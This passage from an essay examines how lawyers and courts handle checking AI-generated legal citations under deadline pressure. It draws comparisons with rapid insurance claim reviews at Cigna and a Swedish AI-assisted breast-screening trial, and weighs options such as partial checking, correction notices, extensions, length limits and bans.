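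In *Kaur v. Desso* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York found bad faith, partly because the lawyer had either avoided checking his sources or ignored the government's warning about the quotations. The government filed its brief on June 20, and he admitted using AI at a hearing on June 24, when the judge asked about the quotations. The emergency might explain the original filing, but it explains those four days less well. He paid a reduced fine of $1,000 and had to prove he had completed a course on AI ethics. The court gave him credit for admitting the error, withdrawing the filing and enrolling in the course.

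Receiving someone else's work late can also reduce a lawyer's penalty. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules through AI-generated authorities in a brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The judge did not fine the third, the local lawyer, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility.

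These courts treated the deadline as a reason for leniency at most, not as a defense. In principle, time could matter more, because the official note to the 1983 version of Rule 11 lists the time available to the signer among the factors that affect what inquiry is reasonable. The note might help a lawyer who misread a difficult decision during an emergency, but it does little for one who cited a case that doesn't exist, because there is nearly always time for a one-minute search.

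### Fast review in medicine

Reviewers can also run out of time because their employer gives them too much to review. In 2023, ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims in which the procedure was not on the company's list for the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches.

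Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple code-matching tool that used no AI and helped pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. That answers the criticism that patients were denied care, but it doesn't explain how a doctor could consider a claim in 1.2 seconds, and a patient whose claim is rejected may still have to pay the bill.

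California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. The law sets no minimum time for the review, but a record showing a decision in 1.2 seconds would be strong evidence that the reviewer had not considered all of this.

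Reducing human review can work well if researchers have tested where it is safe. Swedish breast-screening programs normally have two radiologists read every scan. In a trial of about 106,000 women, an AI system gave each scan in one group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. In the interim results, this cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

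Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although that difference was not statistically significant.

The Swedish radiologists still looked at every scan, and the AI score was used only to determine whether a second person should look too. The researchers could also learn what screening had missed by counting the cancers that appeared later. Courts have no comparable follow-up for briefs, and no one has tested a risk score that lawyers could use to choose which statements need a second reader. A law firm that reduces its review because an AI tool seems confident would be cutting work as the Swedish radiologists did, but without evidence that doing so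 is safe.

### Checking only part of a filing

Without a tested score, a lawyer can still check the riskiest items first. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends adjusting the checking effort to each tool's known failures, but verifying every reference from a general-purpose chatbot individually. For a brief, that means confirming that all the authorities exist, then reading the ones the argument depends on. An automated checker could do part of the existence check, leaving more time for reading.

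Williams lists partial verification among a lawyer's options when checking is costly. The lawyer checks what can be checked, accepts the remaining risk and signs, but may still be liable. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 also allows less checking in some circumstances. But according to Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that no filing should contain citations that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified", and fined each of the lawyers involved $15,000.

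Partial checking is easy to abuse because a firm can call any amount of checking a risk-based review. ABA Journal's *Court rejects monetary sanctions for AI-generated fake cases* describes a lawyer whose firm had contract attorneys write its briefs and a supervisor spot-check the citations. After the court sanctioned her, the lawyer called its standard "unworkable." But spot checks are a poor way to find rare errors. If two of 40 citations are fake and a supervisor checks five at random, the supervisor has a 76% chance of missing both.

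### Filing now and correcting later

A court could let a lawyer file on time with a notice of what remains unchecked, then require a corrected version within a few days. Rule 11 already allows something similar for factual claims, if the filing specifically identifies them as likely to have support after further investigation. The rule has no equivalent for legal authorities, and a lawyer can't truthfully sign the Tenth Circuit's certificate until the review is finished.

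Some courts have been flexible about the paperwork. Ropes & Gray describes a court that, soon after its rule took effect, let parties submit an AI verification certificate after filing and warned that it would otherwise strike the filing. Even with a late certificate, the judge could still expect the original filing to have been checked and to be accurate.

A lawyer could abuse the correction period by filing an unchecked draft and using the period as extra time to check it. The opponent would start answering arguments that the lawyer might withdraw a few days later. In an emergency, the judge might also rule before the correction arrived. Unchecked legal arguments are therefore worst in a request for an immediate order made before the other side has been heard, even though lawyers have the least time to check them there.

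Lawyers could also use the notice to excuse errors after someone else has found them. In *Lipe v. Albuquerque Public Schools* (2025), a lawyer filed a "clarification" three days before a sanctions hearing, describing an earlier filing as an internal draft with placeholder quotations and unverified references. A notice is useful to the judge only if it accompanies the original filing.

If courts allow such notices, they should limit them to genuine emergencies and require the lawyer to confirm first that every authority exists. The correction should only remove or repair material, not add new arguments, and the opponent's time to respond should start when the correction arrives.

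### More time or fewer pages

Extending the deadline is simpler when delay harms nobody. Federal trial judges may grant more time for good cause if a lawyer asks before the deadline passes, and appeals courts have a similar power. A genuine need to finish checking citations seems a better reason than many that judges accept. Lawyers could abuse extensions by routinely using AI to draft everything late and then asking for time to check it, or by delaying a case that their opponent needs resolved.

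Federal trial judges cannot extend the time for certain motions after judgment, and the time to file a notice of appeal is also tightly limited. But a notice of appeal needs no legal argument, so there is almost nothing in it for AI to get wrong. In a case like *Kaur*, an extension would be useless unless the judge also paused the deportation.

Limiting length avoids most of these problems. Federal appellate rules already cap an ordinary main brief at 13,000 words and a motion at 5,200, and trial judges can set shorter limits. For an urgent motion, a judge could ask for five pages and no more than ten authorities. Lawyers might respond by packing several claims into each sentence, and a complicated case may need more space. But unlike every other option, a length limit also gives the opponent and the judge less to check.

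### Bans and minimum review times

Courts can also ban AI drafting where nobody can check the result properly. New South Wales does this for affidavits and witness statements, even when there is plenty of time. Banning AI-drafted legal arguments whenever time is short would be harder to justify, because the lawyer can always cut the draft down to what they can check. Such a ban would also be hard to enforce, and lawyers who ignored it would have a reason to hide their use of AI. It might also take away the only drafting help available to a tenant who has no lawyer and faces an eviction hearing the next morning.

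None of the court rules compared earlier sets a minimum review time, though the Cigna report makes the appeal of one obvious. A minimum of eight minutes may be far too long for a case the lawyer has argued about for years and too short for a 100-page decision. A lawyer could also satisfy such a rule by leaving each case open on a screen, and might bill the client for that time.

Timing is more useful as a warning sign than as proof of careful review. If a verification log shows that a lawyer approved 60 statements in five minutes, a judge has good reason to ask how. But if it shows ten hours, the judge still has to open some of the cited cases to learn whether the lawyer read them carefully.
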